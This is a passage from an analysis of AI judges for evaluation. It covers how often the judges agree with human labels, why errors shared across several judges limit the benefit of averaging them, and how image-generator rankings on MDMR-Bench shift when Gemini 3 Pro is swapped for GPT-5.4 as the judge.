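| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.8% | 0.608 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1% | 0.569 | 0.558 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4% | 0.580 | 0.542 |
| Average of all four | 88.6% | 0.662 | 0.604 |

Averaging the four judges improved the Pearson correlation but raised agreement by only 0.2 percentage points over the best single judge, and it lowered rho slightly. If the judges had made independent errors, a majority vote with ties broken at random would have agreed with people about 95% of the time. Most of the judges' disagreements with people must therefore fall on the same questions. Some of these disagreements may be due to human mistakes, which no panel of judges could fix.

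The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If k judges have errors of the same size and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

times that of one judge. Four judges with independent errors cut it to 25%. At r = 0.8 they cut it only to 85%, and even a thousand judges could not get it below 80%.

Fine-tuned judges are especially likely to share errors if they learned from the same examples. Huang and colleagues trained three judges on the training data for Prometheus, another judge. One of the three was about one-twentieth the size of the others and built on a different kind of model. The judges' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but only 0.81 to 0.85 with the reference scores. If their errors were independent, their scores should correlate with one another at about 0.7. A second judge fine-tuned on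 FactJudge's 8,000 examples would probably add very little, whatever base model it used.

A second judge is more useful for checking whether a ranking depends on the first judge. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also covers images made from several references. Gemini 3 Pro judges them by answering a checklist, and the researchers repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.4 on the same images and questions. The top six generators received these overall scores.

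| Generator | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 77.5 | 75.2 |

The top three models stayed in order, while the fourth fell to sixth. Part of this change in ranking is noise. When the researchers generated and judged one group of 101 cases three times with the same judge, the two Seedream models swapped places in one of the runs.

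The choice of judge may also matter a little. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.4 lowered the scores of OpenAI's two generators by about 2.4 points and those of Google's two Nano Banana models by about 3.4. This difference of about one point is too small to affect the top three, but it is as large as the gaps between fourth and sixth place.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main results do not depend on Gemini. This is reasonable for the top places in the ranking, but Gemini also wrote the questions that both judges answered, so both would miss an error that no question covered. Human auditors found fault with only 37 of 2,962 questions, but they were not looking for missing ones.

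Comparing two judges' verdicts can also help decide which answers people should check. Suppose each judge is wrong on 12% of answers and people review every disagreement. If the judges' errors are independent, people would review 21% of the answers, and 1.4% would still have wrong verdicts. If the judges share two-thirds of their errors, people would review only 8%, but both judges would be wrong on another 8%. People would find those shared errors only by labeling answers where the judges agree.
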